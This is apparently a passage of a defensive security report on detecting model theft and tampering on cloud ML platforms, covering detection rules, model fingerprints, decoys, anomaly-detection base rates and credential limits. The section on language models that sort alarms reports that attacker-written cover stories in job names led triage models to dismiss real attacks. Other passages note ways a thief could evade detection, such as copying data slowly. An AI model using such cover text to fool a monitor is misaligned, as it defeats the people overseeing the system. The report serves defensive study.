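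Few open rules cover machine-learning platforms directly. In December 2026, detection.fyi, a website that catalogues detection rules, listed two under its SageMaker tag, both from Elastic. One is the rule for notebook scripts, and neither covers reading a model's files.

The other, Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* (2026), addresses attackers who start a job under a more powerful role than their own. It flags an identity that gives a SageMaker job, notebook or pipeline a role that the identity has not used this way in the past seven days. The rule doesn't compare the role's permissions with the identity's, so an analyst has to check whether the role is more powerful.

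The rule's seven-day history is short for machine-learning work. If someone at the bank retrained a model by hand once a month, the rule would flag her every time. Elastic acknowledges that new pipelines and new team members will also trigger it. The rule has a severity of "high" and the tag "Noise: Unknown", so a company that installs it has to find out for itself how many false alarms to expect. The rule would also miss an attacker who added code to the bank's nightly pipeline, because the pipeline would keep using its normal role.

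Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* is a true sequence rule for Bedrock, AWS's service for using ready-made models. It matches when someone lists the available models and then runs one with a key that does not expire by itself. It is meant to detect misuse of a paid service rather than theft of a file. A developer trying Bedrock for the first time may also list models and then run one, and Elastic suggests that companies move such work from long-term keys to roles, which would remove the harmless matches. The bank could reduce harmless matches in its own rules in a similar way. For instance, if it told staff to find models on an internal web page, fewer of them would have a reason to list models through the programming interface.

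A rule's name can be misleading. Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) covers Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. Its published query counts requests to list a service's access keys and alerts when the count reaches 100 or when a single response is very long. But a thief needs only one request to get a key, and getting a key is not the same as copying a model.

The closest match to the theft of the fraud model is a commercial alert from Palo Alto Networks, a security company. It fires when an identity that doesn't usually handle model files reads one, which requires a learned baseline of past activity. The company rates the alert's severity as "Informational", probably because new colleagues and new jobs set it off so often.

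Microsoft's published searches mostly concern how staff use AI services. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes a search for activity on sensitive files within four hours of traffic from an employee's computer to services such as ChatGPT. The file activity can come after the traffic, so a match does not show that the file was sent anywhere.

Another of their searches flags heavy use of AI services at night and at weekends, on the grounds that scripts, unlike people, don't need sleep. A third labels steady, fast traffic from one address as low risk because it looks like ordinary automation. Neither assumption would work well on the bank's platform, where routine jobs run all night and a thief's script might be just as steady. Raae_ and Chavarria call their searches production-ready but give no error rates.

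*Precision over Noise* (2025) measured false alarms for a simpler kind of rule, which checks settings instead of matching sequences of actions. It examined a commercial product's alerts about publicly accessible storage in a simulated environment with more than 1,000 storage locations. Over 80% of the alerts from the default rules were false. This figure can't be applied to Hawkins's rules, but it shows that an established product's default rules can produce mostly false alerts until the customer adapts them.

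Some of these rules have labels from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that sorts techniques by the attacker's aim. Palo Alto Networks labels its alert as collection of machine-learning artifacts. A replaced model could come under persistence, or keeping access to a system, where ATLAS mentions manipulated models and poisoned training data. Elastic instead labels its role-passing rule as the use of a valid cloud account, a technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The labels help a company see which attacks its rules cover, but they don't measure how well a rule works.

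### Download size, promotions and outbound transfers

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three signals for spotting an insider or a credential thief who takes a model from a registry. The paper argues for better monitoring of applications built on large language models and does not cover attacks on training. It reports no detection or false positive rates for the signals.

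The simplest signal is download size. A description of the fraud model may be a few kilobytes and its weights many megabytes, so the size of a response can show whether somebody is browsing the registry or downloading a file. The thief and the scientist download the same number of bytes, so size can't distinguish them.

Another is an unusual promotion, in which somebody moves an experimental model into production. Zhang and colleagues say this may help an attacker plant a backdoor or substitute a model that is easier to steal, but they don't regard it as a cause of theft in itself. A thief who only wants a copy doesn't need to promote a model. Hawkins's attacker also avoids promotion by overwriting the file behind an entry that a reviewer has already approved.

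The most promising signal for these rules is a large read from the registry followed by a transfer of a similar amount of data to outside storage. The signal includes where the data went, which the storage log does not record, so it could catch the altered evaluation job. That job normally sends only scores, which stay inside the bank.

This rule works only if the bank records its network traffic and knows which destinations are normal. A scientist who takes a model home to work on it would also match the rule. To evade it, an attacker could send the copy slowly over several weeks, or move it to a storage location they control on the same cloud platform, as in Mandiant's case of the stolen cloud keys. A transfer within the platform might not appear as outbound traffic, depending on how the bank collects its records.

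### Checking that a model file is unchanged

All these rules rely on some idea of what normal users do. The bank doesn't need to know what is normal to detect a replaced model, because it has approved a particular file. Any other file in its place is wrong, even if the request that put it there was ordinary.

When the reviewer approves the fraud model, a program computes a short string, called a fingerprint, from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The bank keeps the fingerprint where people with write access to model storage cannot edit it. Before the scoring service loads the model, it computes the fingerprint again and does not start if the two differ.

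Zhang and colleagues recommend this check and add a digital signature, which the approving system makes with a secret key. An attacker who overwrote both the model and its recorded fingerprint would still need that key to forge a signature. They also suggest tracing each model back to a successful build on a trusted machine, and raising an alarm when anything except the approved deployment account changes the registry.

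Routine work almost never triggers a false alarm. A colleague who overwrites the approved file to correct a mistake would trigger the check, but the bank probably wants to know about that too.

Its main weakness is that it protects only what happens after approval. If an attacker changes the training code and the model passes review, the bank will fingerprint and sign the attacker's model. The alarm for registry changes would also miss an altered pipeline, because the pipeline still uses the approved account. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* lets customers exempt approved pipelines, so an attacker who controlled one would be exempt too.

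Every program that loads the model also has to check its fingerprint. If only the scoring service does, a malicious file can still run its instructions in the scientist's notebook. Someone with control of the scoring machine could alter the model in memory after the check, so Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring the running program separately. The check also doesn't detect theft, because copying the model doesn't change the file or its fingerprint.

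### Decoy models and credentials

To catch somebody who only reads files, the bank could plant one that nobody has a reason to open, such as a registered model that looks like a newer version of the fraud model but that no job uses. A single read of that file would justify an alarm. The bank would need object-level logging for only one storage location, which would cost almost nothing because there should be no reads to record.

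A decoy credential works similarly. The bank could create a real account with no permissions and leave its key where Hawkins's attackers find theirs, such as in a shared folder or a notebook. The platform would refuse whatever a thief tried with the key, but it would log the attempt. The bank might then learn that someone was looking for keys before the thief found one that worked.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents tested the credentials they had found and uploaded their first malicious dataset a day later. A decoy planted among those credentials could have given the company a day's warning, provided that the alarm reached staff at the weekend.

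There is little published evidence on decoys in model registries. The closest proposal from Zhang and colleagues addresses a different problem, leaks between customers who share an AI service. The operator puts a unique made-up string into one customer's data and searches other customers' output for it. Zhang and colleagues give no results for this method either.

Legitimate programs and staff will access some decoys. A backup job reads every file, and a new employee may open a decoy model because its name suggests it is the latest. Someone might even deploy it by mistake. The bank could warn its staff, but then a dishonest employee, or an attacker who reads staff messages, would know which file to avoid.

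Decoys also have to be convincing. A real model in the registry has training runs, earlier versions and regular use, and a careful thief may notice that the decoy has none of these. An automated tool that downloads everything probably won't check. Somebody who already knows which file they want won't open the decoy at all, and the scientist has known where the fraud model is since she began testing it.

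## Anomaly detection when attacks are rare

An audit rule or a decoy works only if the bank has guessed something about the thief. An anomaly detector needs less guesswork. It compares new activity with a baseline, a description of past activity, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. It can therefore flag a kind of theft that nobody at the bank has thought of, but it also flags unusual days that have nothing to do with theft, which are far more common than thefts.

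### How a detector builds a baseline

The bank first has to choose what the detector compares. Suppose it chooses the identity-day, meaning everything one person or program did in one day. The detector reads a few weeks of logs for each identity and stores a summary, such as the usual amount of data read and hours of work. It then scores each new day by how much that day differs from the summary and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more thefts but produces more false alarms.

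The table shows five common features, with invented examples for the bank's data scientist.

| Feature | Normal for her | Possible theft | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | One model on a Monday | Twenty models in a day | A weekend of tuning jobs |
| New resources | The fraud model and its test data | The mortgage model | A move to the mortgage team |
| Time | Office hours | Three in the morning | A job she scheduled |
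| Destination | The bank's own storage | An unknown outside server | A new source of software packages |
| Order of actions | Reads one entry, then its files | Lists every model, then reads files | A search for an old version |

A new employee has no history on her first day, so the detector has no personal baseline for her. It can instead compare her with a peer group, such as the rest of the fraud team. If they all download the fraud model, her first download of it will look normal, but so will a thief's first download with her token.

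Scheduled jobs are more regular than people, so a workload such as the nightly evaluation job can have a very narrow baseline. But the baseline has to change whenever the job does, and if the job shared a role with the scientist's notebook, the role's history would mix activity from both.

Palo Alto Networks' *ML artifacts destruction* documents the time windows for one commercial alert, which fires when an identity deletes several machine-learning artifacts. The activation period is 14 days, the training period 30 days and the test period one hour. The product therefore appears to need two weeks of logs before it can raise the alert, and then to compare an hour's deletions with those of the past month. The alert does not cover copying. If it did, 30 days of history would be too short to cover work that the bank does once a quarter, much as Elastic's seven days are too short for monthly work.

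### From a false positive rate to precision

Suppose the bank watches 400 identities for 250 working days, and a thief is active on five of those 100,000 identity-days. The bank buys a detector that catches 90% of malicious days and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate).

Over the year the detector raises 4.5 true alarms on average (90% of 5) and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,995). Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 4.5 divided by about 1,004, or roughly 0.45%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates:

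precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of days that are malicious, T is the share of those days that the detector catches, and F is the false positive rate. At the bank, p is 0.00005, T is 0.9 and F is 0.01.

Catching every malicious day would hardly help, because five true alarms and 1,000 false ones still give a precision of only 0.5%. The bank has to reduce false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it can have only 4.5 false ones a year, a false positive rate of about 0.0045%, or one harmless day in 22,000.

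One analyst may still be able to handle the workload, since a thousand false alarms a year is four per working day. But she would check more than 200 harmless alarms for each real one, and might well stop looking carefully before a real one appeared.

### Requiring two signals at once

The bank could require two signals to fire on the same day before raising an alarm, for example an unusual volume and an unusual hour. If each has the same error rates as before and they are independent, both will fire on 81% of malicious days and 0.01% of harmless ones. That gives about four true alarms and ten false ones a year. If the bank instead raised an alarm when either signal fired, it would have nearly twice as many false alarms as with one signal.

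| Detector | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false positive rate | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| One signal, 0.0045% false positive rate | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Two independent signals | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Two signals that share a tenth of their false alarms | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Two signals are independent here if, on a harmless day, one firing doesn't make the other more likely to fire. Signals often aren't independent. When the scientist starts work on a mortgage model, she reads more data, opens files she has never opened and stays late to finish, so one harmless project sets off the signals for volume, new resources and time together. Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit, as the last row of the table shows.

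CrowdStrike, a security company, had a version of this problem with a detector for AWS logs. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, report that organisations routinely create new resources, which can cause bursts of false alerts. They filtered the detector's alerts with a second model, based on the kinds of action an account takes rather than the resources it uses. The two models still share some inputs, including the time, error codes and the type of program making the request, so their mistakes are probably not independent.

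*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a different remedy, used in Google's detector for insider threats. The detector drops an alarm if several people with similar co-workers open similar resources at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut false positives more than 20-fold at the strictest settings. It would help the bank when a whole team starts a project, but not when the scientist starts one alone.

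The bank could also choose signals that are unlikely to share a harmless cause. A new project changes what the scientist reads and when, but it doesn't normally cause her token to be used in two countries within an hour.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls when attacks are rare, even if the detector does well in a test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a small network of a couple of dozen users. It assumes a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

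Axelsson thought that people would start to ignore a detector if half its alarms were false, even if the alarms were few enough to check. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and acknowledged that nobody had run similar experiments on security staff. The anomaly detectors whose published results he examined had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his standard allowed.

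He cautioned that his probabilities were subjective and that nobody had yet shown that detectors could not meet the standard. He also noted that someone using a stolen identity may leave far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence.

At the bank, the thief is active on five days, and the detector only has to catch one for an investigator to find the rest. If the days were independent, a detector that caught just 45% of malicious days would flag at least one of the five 95% of the time. The bank could therefore set a stricter threshold and accept more missed days. However, the days are unlikely to be fully independent, because a theft that looks normal on Monday will probably look normal on Tuesday.

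Other researchers accept the arithmetic but change how the organisation responds to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time, and rejects both acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting suits a slow theft better than a fast one like the compromise on Azure Kubernetes Service, where the credentials were stolen in 86 seconds. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as real detections. The bank might find that a few causes, such as new projects, account for most of its thousand false alarms.

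### Why learned detectors disappoint

By 2010 researchers had published many detectors that used machine learning, but few organisations relied on them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that machine learning is better at finding things similar to the examples it was trained on than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity.

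Errors also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may let someone steal the bank's model. Sommer and Paxson added that normal network traffic varies enormously and that researchers had little realistic data to test on. Even a correct anomaly score shows only that something is unusual, so an analyst must still determine whether it is malicious. Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers focus on a narrow, well-understood threat.

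Google's Facade is probably the best reply to Sommer and Paxson, because it has been in use since 2018. It deals with the shortage of attack examples by making artificial ones. The system takes real records of employees opening documents, database tables and internal services, and pairs each action with a different employee chosen at random. It learns to tell the real pairs from the mismatched ones, which turns the search for novelty into the kind of task that Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning did well.

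Facade describes a document by the people who have opened it before, and an employee mainly by the colleagues she meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with. Kantchelian and colleagues show that its ranking should approach a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action and employee type) / (P(action) × P(employee type))

Suppose 1% of all reads at the bank are of fraud-model files, but 20% of the fraud team's reads are. The lift is 20, so such a read is normal for that team. If 0.01% of the marketing team's reads are of those files, the lift is 0.01, and a read by someone in marketing gets a high anomaly score. A read of a rarely opened file therefore gets a high score only if the employee's team opens that file much less often than employees overall.

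### Google's test with fifteen volunteers

To test the system, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, using their own credentials. One of the four targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. Investigators matched 980 recorded events to the simulated attacks.

If analysts had audited the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers. Over two weeks that is 140 audits, so about one audit in 40 would have found an attacker. That is a good result for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but most of the attackers would have gone unnoticed.

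The paper reports a false positive rate below 0.0003% for the single most suspicious attack event. Google's logs contain about 10 billion events a year after simplification, so even at 0.0003%, analysts would have to check about 80 events a day. They are better off ranking people than events, which is how Google reduces the number of audits to ten.

Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade cannot detect malicious actions that look like a user's everyday ones, and that it is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse files relevant to their own work. Ding, the Google engineer who uploaded trade secrets in 2022 and 2023, seems to have been such an employee, although the paper doesn't mention him. Facade would probably also miss a thief who uses the scientist's token to download the model she downloads every week. It has a better chance of detecting a thief who explores other teams' models.

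### Studies of command lines

Researchers who study living-off-the-land attacks usually train a classifier on labelled examples of malicious and harmless commands. This differs from learning a baseline, but the low base rate affects both methods. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) trained classifiers for 16 programs that come with Windows. In testing, precision averaged 99.8%, and the classifiers caught 99% of malicious commands. In a second test, they flagged all 83 malicious commands, though some of these came from the training data, while Microsoft's Defender flagged eight.

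Stamp then ran the classifiers on live commands from many customers' computers and got far more false positives than expected. Stamp gives no count but attributes the excess to the base rate. Stamp had balanced the data by generating artificial malicious examples, and balanced data can make precision look much better than it will be in use. The bank's detector, with its 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 99% instead of 0.45% if half the data were malicious.

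Researchers at Adobe used more realistic proportions of malicious to harmless commands. *Machine Learning and Feature Engineering for Detecting Living off the Land Attacks* (Boros, Cotaie and colleagues, 2022) used 1,609 malicious Linux commands and several million harmless ones, and reported an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught and has a maximum of 1. A follow-up, *Deep Dive into Hunting for LotLs Using Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (Boros and Cotaie, 2023), reported an F1 score of 0.976 on 1,826 malicious and 24 million harmless commands.

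An F1 score of 0.976 requires precision of at least 95%. With so few malicious commands, that means at most about four false alarms per million harmless commands. A detector can therefore work despite a very low base rate if the attacks look different enough from ordinary work.

But Boros, Cotaie and colleagues had removed from the original collection any command that on its own could belong to either an attack or normal operations. Feature misuse consists largely of such ambiguous actions, so the studies don't test the bank's problem. The method also depended heavily on patterns that experts had written by hand. Without them, the F1 score of one type of classifier fell from 0.965 to 0.79.

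### Studies of cloud logs and a simulated company

CrowdStrike's study is closer to the bank's situation because it used 60 days of AWS logs from five real organisations. The detector treats each request as a link between an account and a resource, and learns which links are likely. Nandan and colleagues trained it on the first 95% of the period and tested it on roughly the last three days. A security expert then rated every alert. Added together, the results for the five organisations are:

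| Method | Alerts | No security risk | Low risk | Medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 1,066 | 942 | 114 | 10 |
| Simple statistical rules | 3,358 | 3,282 | 75 | 1 |

About 12% of the learned detector's alerts were worth at least some attention, compared with 2% for the rules. None of these was a confirmed attack. The most serious alerts seemed to involve people who had connected Amazon storage to their computers as a network drive and taken destructive actions. Nobody reviewed the activity that neither method flagged, so the number of attacks both missed is unknown.

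The detector keeps only a file's storage location, not its name. If the scientist regularly reads test data from the location that also holds the bank's models, the detector would not treat another model there as a new resource when she first reads it. It also failed to flag the manual deletion of a storage location, which the rules caught, because the same account had used that location shortly before. The scientist's earlier activity would help hide a thief using her token in the same way.

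None of these studies reports results on logs from a real machine-learning platform. The command studies used data from ordinary computers, Google used its corporate logs, and CrowdStrike did not separate out activity on services such as SageMaker.

The nearest substitute is a simulation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. Its 26 types of attack include theft of model weights, for example by a personal job that loads a saved copy of a production model.

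Baselines of each identity's behaviour detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they detected 7%. A detector that learned the usual order of actions did worse, raising about 14,000 false alarms a day and detecting 4% of the attacks when held to the same limit. Large reads that appeared in only one log went undetected until Canale added a baseline for each combination of identity, database table and hour, which detected 29 of these 39 reads.

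The best system found 71% of attacks within the limit. It gave less weight to signals that fire often and added up the rest across linked people, devices and programs, so several weak signs about connected identities could produce one alarm. Canale calls the positive results best cases, because the simulated company logs everything and can link every identity across its systems. Canale's systems found red-team activity within the limit only once on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had one kind of log and no such links.

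### Language models that sort alarms

If the bank can't avoid a thousand false alarms, it might have a language model read them first. In Canale's experiments, the model received each alarm with up to 25 of the events behind it and some information about the identities, and could close the alarm if it classified the activity as harmless. It closed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks.

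At those rates, the bank's false alarms would fall from 1,000 to about 100, and its true alarms, those on days when the thief was active, from 4.5 to about three. Precision would rise from 0.45% to nearly 3%. This might be an improvement for a company whose analysts already ignore most alarms. The exact rates may differ outside a simulation.

The model also reads text that an attacker can write, such as the name or description of a job. Canale found that cover stories in such fields led the model to close more alerts about real attacks, despite instructions to distrust every field. A small model that Canale had trained on labelled alerts wrongly closed 36% of those for unfamiliar types of attack. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs.

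Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most serious alarms directly to people, and the model could close the others only when it was very confident. With Google's Gemini 4 in this role, the complete system kept 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 10%, and in three new simulations the model did close four attacks. On types of attack that were not used to tune it, the system detected only 17%, so better triage did not make up for what the earlier stages missed.

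Hugging Face found its July 2026 intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts alerts, but one success can't show how many attacks such a model would dismiss as harmless. Researchers are also testing models that do more of the investigation. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, includes tools for searching cloud audit logs and retrieving everything a given identity did. An agent with such tools could check whether the scientist had opened a file before, but it would still have to ask her or someone else why she opened it this time.

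### AI agents as ordinary users

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks through other software, add legitimate activity to the same logs. If the bank gives 400 agents their own identities and the number of thefts stays the same, the detector covers 200,000 identity-days and raises about 2,000 false alarms a year. Precision halves to about 0.22%, and the bank would need half the previous false positive rate to reach 50% precision.

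If the bank's analysts can't check more alarms than before, the bank will have to raise the threshold and miss more thefts. Canale found a similar effect. When the simulated company grew to ten times its size, the share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day halved. That company added machines and people rather than agents, but the growth puts the same strain on analysts.

The effect may be worse if agents work under their users' credentials. Suppose the scientist asks an agent to compare all the bank's models overnight. Her baseline then includes listing the registry and reading many models at three in the morning, so a thief with her token can do the same without standing out. Giving the agent a separate identity would keep its work out of her baseline.

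An agent with its own identity needs a baseline too. An agent that checks the fraud model's accuracy every night may be as predictable as the existing evaluation job, but a general research assistant is less predictable because it opens different files for every question. Facade can't supply this baseline because it describes people through their meetings, code reviews and managers. Kantchelian and colleagues say that how to describe service accounts and AI agents is an open question.

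More automation could also make some attacks easier to detect. Nandan and colleagues observed fewer severe alerts in organisations that automated their administration and strictly limited what people could do directly, and they argue that unusual activity stands out more there. Five organisations are too few to establish this, and most of the severe findings involved people using unusual tools.

### Staying within the baseline

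A baseline can limit an intruder even when it produces no alarm. An intruder who stays within the scientist's normal activity can copy no more data in a day than she does and open only the kinds of file that she and her colleagues open. Copying the bank's full transaction history under those conditions might take months. In that time the credential may expire, the bank may remove a permission, or someone may notice a session that the scientist can't explain.

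A detector that keeps learning may come to treat an intruder's activity as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding the simulated attacks to Facade's training data as if they were ordinary work. The system still found some attacks when the data contained four copies of each, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance. To exploit this, an intruder would have to repeat the same suspicious actions many times, and the earliest repetitions would be most likely to raise an alarm.

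So an intruder who stays within the baseline has to work more slowly. How much that helps the bank depends on what the intruder wants. The slower pace could delay the theft of a data lake considerably, but the fraud model is small enough to copy in full during one ordinary Monday download.

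## Credentials and transfer limits that reduce what misuse can reach

Even if the bank never recognises the thief's Monday download as a theft, it can limit in advance how many models a stolen token can access, how long the token works, and how quickly anyone can transfer data out. These limits apply equally to the scientist and the thief, so the bank doesn't have to tell them apart.

### Five limits on a credential

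| Limit | Example for the scientist's token | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Reads files but can't write them | Copy a model, but not replace it |
| Resource | Opens only the fraud model | Copy the fraud model |
| Duration | Works for one hour | Copy whatever downloads within the hour |
| Network location | Works only from the bank's network | Use it from a computer inside the bank |
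| Proof of possession | Works only with a key locked inside her laptop | Send requests from her laptop |

Proof of possession requires anyone using a credential to show that the platform issued it to them. The scientist's current token works for anyone who copies it. The bank could tie the token to a secret key stored in a chip on her laptop. The chip would sign each request without releasing the key, and the platform would refuse any request without a valid signature.

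AWS's access keys offer a weaker version of this. A program signs each request with the secret key instead of sending it, so someone who intercepts a request can't learn the key. But people often keep these keys in ordinary files, and the attacker in IBM's SageMaker demonstration finds them in public code.

Tying tokens to machines would not by itself stop the device code phishing in IBM's Azure scenario, because the attacker starts the sign-in and the platform would tie the new token to the attacker's machine. The bank would also have to refuse sign-ins from machines it had not registered.

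An expiry date helps most when thieves use a credential long after stealing it. The Snowflake thieves used one login that an infostealer had collected more than three years earlier. Expiry helps much less against a fast theft, such as the 86-second one on Azure Kubernetes Service. Ray's shared token has none of the five limits.

### How AWS issues a credential to one job

The role that the scientist names for a training job has a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role and must include SageMaker. SageMaker then gets temporary credentials for the role from AWS's Security Token Service. The job's program uses them to read the dataset and save the model. If the credentials expire before the job ends, the job's machine fetches new ones.

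A program can also request temporary keys directly and choose how long they last, from 15 minutes up to a maximum that the administrator sets for the role, which can't exceed 12 hours. The request can include a session policy, an extra set of rules for those keys alone. The keys then allow only what both the role and the session policy allow, so a session policy can only reduce the role's permissions.

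The short lifetime therefore comes almost automatically, but the bank still has to narrow the scope. If all jobs run under one broad role, each gets temporary access to every model. To issue a credential for a single model, the bank needs either a separate role for that model or its own program that requests keys with a session policy limited to that model.

Anyone who copies temporary keys from the job's machine can use them elsewhere until they expire. A rule that limits their use to the bank's network would make the copies useless to an outsider.

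### Counting model-hours

Suppose the scientist's token can read all 120 of the bank's models and is valid for 90 days. One way to measure its exposure is to multiply models by hours, which gives 120 × 90 × 24, or 259,200 model-hours. A credential that lets one job read one model for one hour exposes one model-hour.

That comparison is slightly unfair because a nightly job needs a new credential every night. Over 90 days, the job's credentials expose a total of 90 model-hours, which is still 2,880 times less.

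Credentials with the same score can carry very different risks. A token that opens all 120 models for one hour and a token that opens one model for five days both score 120. If the models are small, the one-hour token is much more dangerous, because a thief could copy all 120 before it expired. The bank therefore gains more by reducing the number of models a token opens than by shortening its life.

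The measure also gives the live fraud model and a forgotten experiment the same value. The bank could weight each model, for example by the cost of replacing it, but it would have to guess what a thief would pay for the model or could do with it. The measure also leaves out permission to overwrite a model, which may be worse than permission to copy it.

Short-lived job credentials protect against theft from a job's machine, but their most serious gap is that they don't limit who can request them. If the scientist's account can start a job on any of the 120 models, a thief with her login can start 120 jobs and get a credential for each. An attacker who changes the pipeline's code can use a new credential every night until somebody notices. The bank therefore has to limit separately what each account may start or edit.

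A confirmed incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved both what a credential could reach and how long the access lasted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took model weights.

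If the key had given access only to the models the contractors needed for their work, they probably could not have reached Mythos Preview. Making the key expire sooner might have helped less, because they might have used the same flaw to get another one.

### IBM's advice for each platform

Hawkins and Thompson give separate advice for the three platforms in their study, and Hawkins adds advice for training systems in general.

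| Platform | Main advice on access | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| BigML | Replace keys often, and use alternative keys with narrower access | Duration, actions and resources |
| Azure Machine Learning | Assign permissions by role, isolate the network and protect stored secrets | Actions, resources and network location |
| Vertex AI | Give people and programs only the access they need, turn off external network addresses, and set up a network perimeter | Actions, resources and network location |
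| Training systems in general | Put expiry dates on access tokens, use separate accounts for platform work, and restrict which addresses can reach stored models | Duration, identity and network location |

The BigML advice is probably the most urgent, because the platform's keys have no expiry date. In IBM's demonstration, the attacker finds such a key in public source code, and a key that a programmer published years ago might still work. If the bank replaced its keys every month, a leaked key would work for a month at most. An alternative key restricted to one project would also have limited the attacker to that project's datasets.

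Giving the scientist separate accounts for email and the platform helps against attacks that begin in the office. The bank would keep the platform password in a system that controls and records its use. Malicious software that stole her email login would then get no access to models. A phisher could still persuade her to approve a sign-in with the platform account.

On Vertex AI, VPC Service Controls puts a perimeter around chosen Google Cloud services. The perimeter can refuse a request from outside even if the request has a valid token. It could stop the attacker in IBM's demonstration from using the engineer's stolen token on a rented server, but perhaps not on the engineer's own workstation. It can also block copying to another customer's storage, which even the narrowest role can't prevent if its holder needs to read the file.

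Some of Hawkins's advice reduces exposure without changing anyone's credentials or permissions. He recommends shutting down idle machines automatically and limiting how long a notebook can run a program, which would cut off an intruder who relied on either. He also advises deleting old artifacts. If 100 of the bank's 120 models were abandoned experiments, deleting them would cut the 90-day token's exposure from 259,200 to 43,200 model-hours.

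IBM presents all this advice as good practice, not as a test result, so it does not estimate how many thefts the advice would prevent.

### Access that nobody uses

The case for narrower credentials depends on how much access goes unused, but there is little good evidence about this on machine-learning platforms. Microsoft reported that 51% of the workload identities it observed were inactive, but this figure doesn't include unused access held by active identities, such as one that uses only three of the 120 models it can access. AWS's permissive sample policies and Hugging Face's remarks about overly broad access suggest that excess access is common, but neither measures it.

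The bank can find excess permissions by comparing what each identity is allowed to do with what the logs show it did over the past 90 days. If a role can read 120 models and has read three, the bank can consider removing access to the other 117. The comparison needs object-level logging, and 90 days of history could miss a model that a team opens once a year for an audit, so the bank would have to ask the teams before removing access or be ready to restore it quickly.

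### Refused requests as a warning

Narrow permissions also make misuse easier to spot in the logs. Suppose the role for the bank's evaluation job allows it only to read one model, read one dataset and write scores. If someone steals the job's credential and tries to list the bank's models, the platform refuses and records the attempt. Under a broad role, the same request would succeed, and its log entry could look like a colleague exploring the registry.

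In IBM's demonstrations, the attacker lists what is available before downloading anything, so the bank might get its warning, a refused request, before it loses a file. A decoy credential has a similar effect, but the bank would have to plant it.

AWS's default log includes refused attempts to list models, but refused reads of stored files appear only with object-level logging.

Refusals also have harmless causes, such as a new version of the evaluation program that needs another dataset. Suppose the bank's scheduled jobs cause 200 refusals in the month after it narrows their roles, and four a month once it has corrected the mistakes. If one theft a year also causes a refusal, about 2% of the 49 refusals in a year at the lower rate will be real attacks. That precision is low, but it is higher than the 0.45% of the anomaly detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the analyst has 48 false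 alarms to check instead of 1,000.

Refused requests are less useful as a sign of misuse on scientists' accounts, because people often click on things they are not allowed to open. A thief who has a job's credentials and already knows which model the job reads can copy that model without causing a refusal.

### Objections to narrow access

Researchers often can't say in advance what they will need. The scientist may want to look at ten other models before she finds one with a useful method, and she is unlikely to bother if she has to wait a day for each. Most of that search requires only descriptions and scores. The bank could let every scientist read those, keep the model files closed, and grant a week's access to a particular file on request. If 30 scientists each made two requests a week, checking them at five minutes each would take five hours a week.

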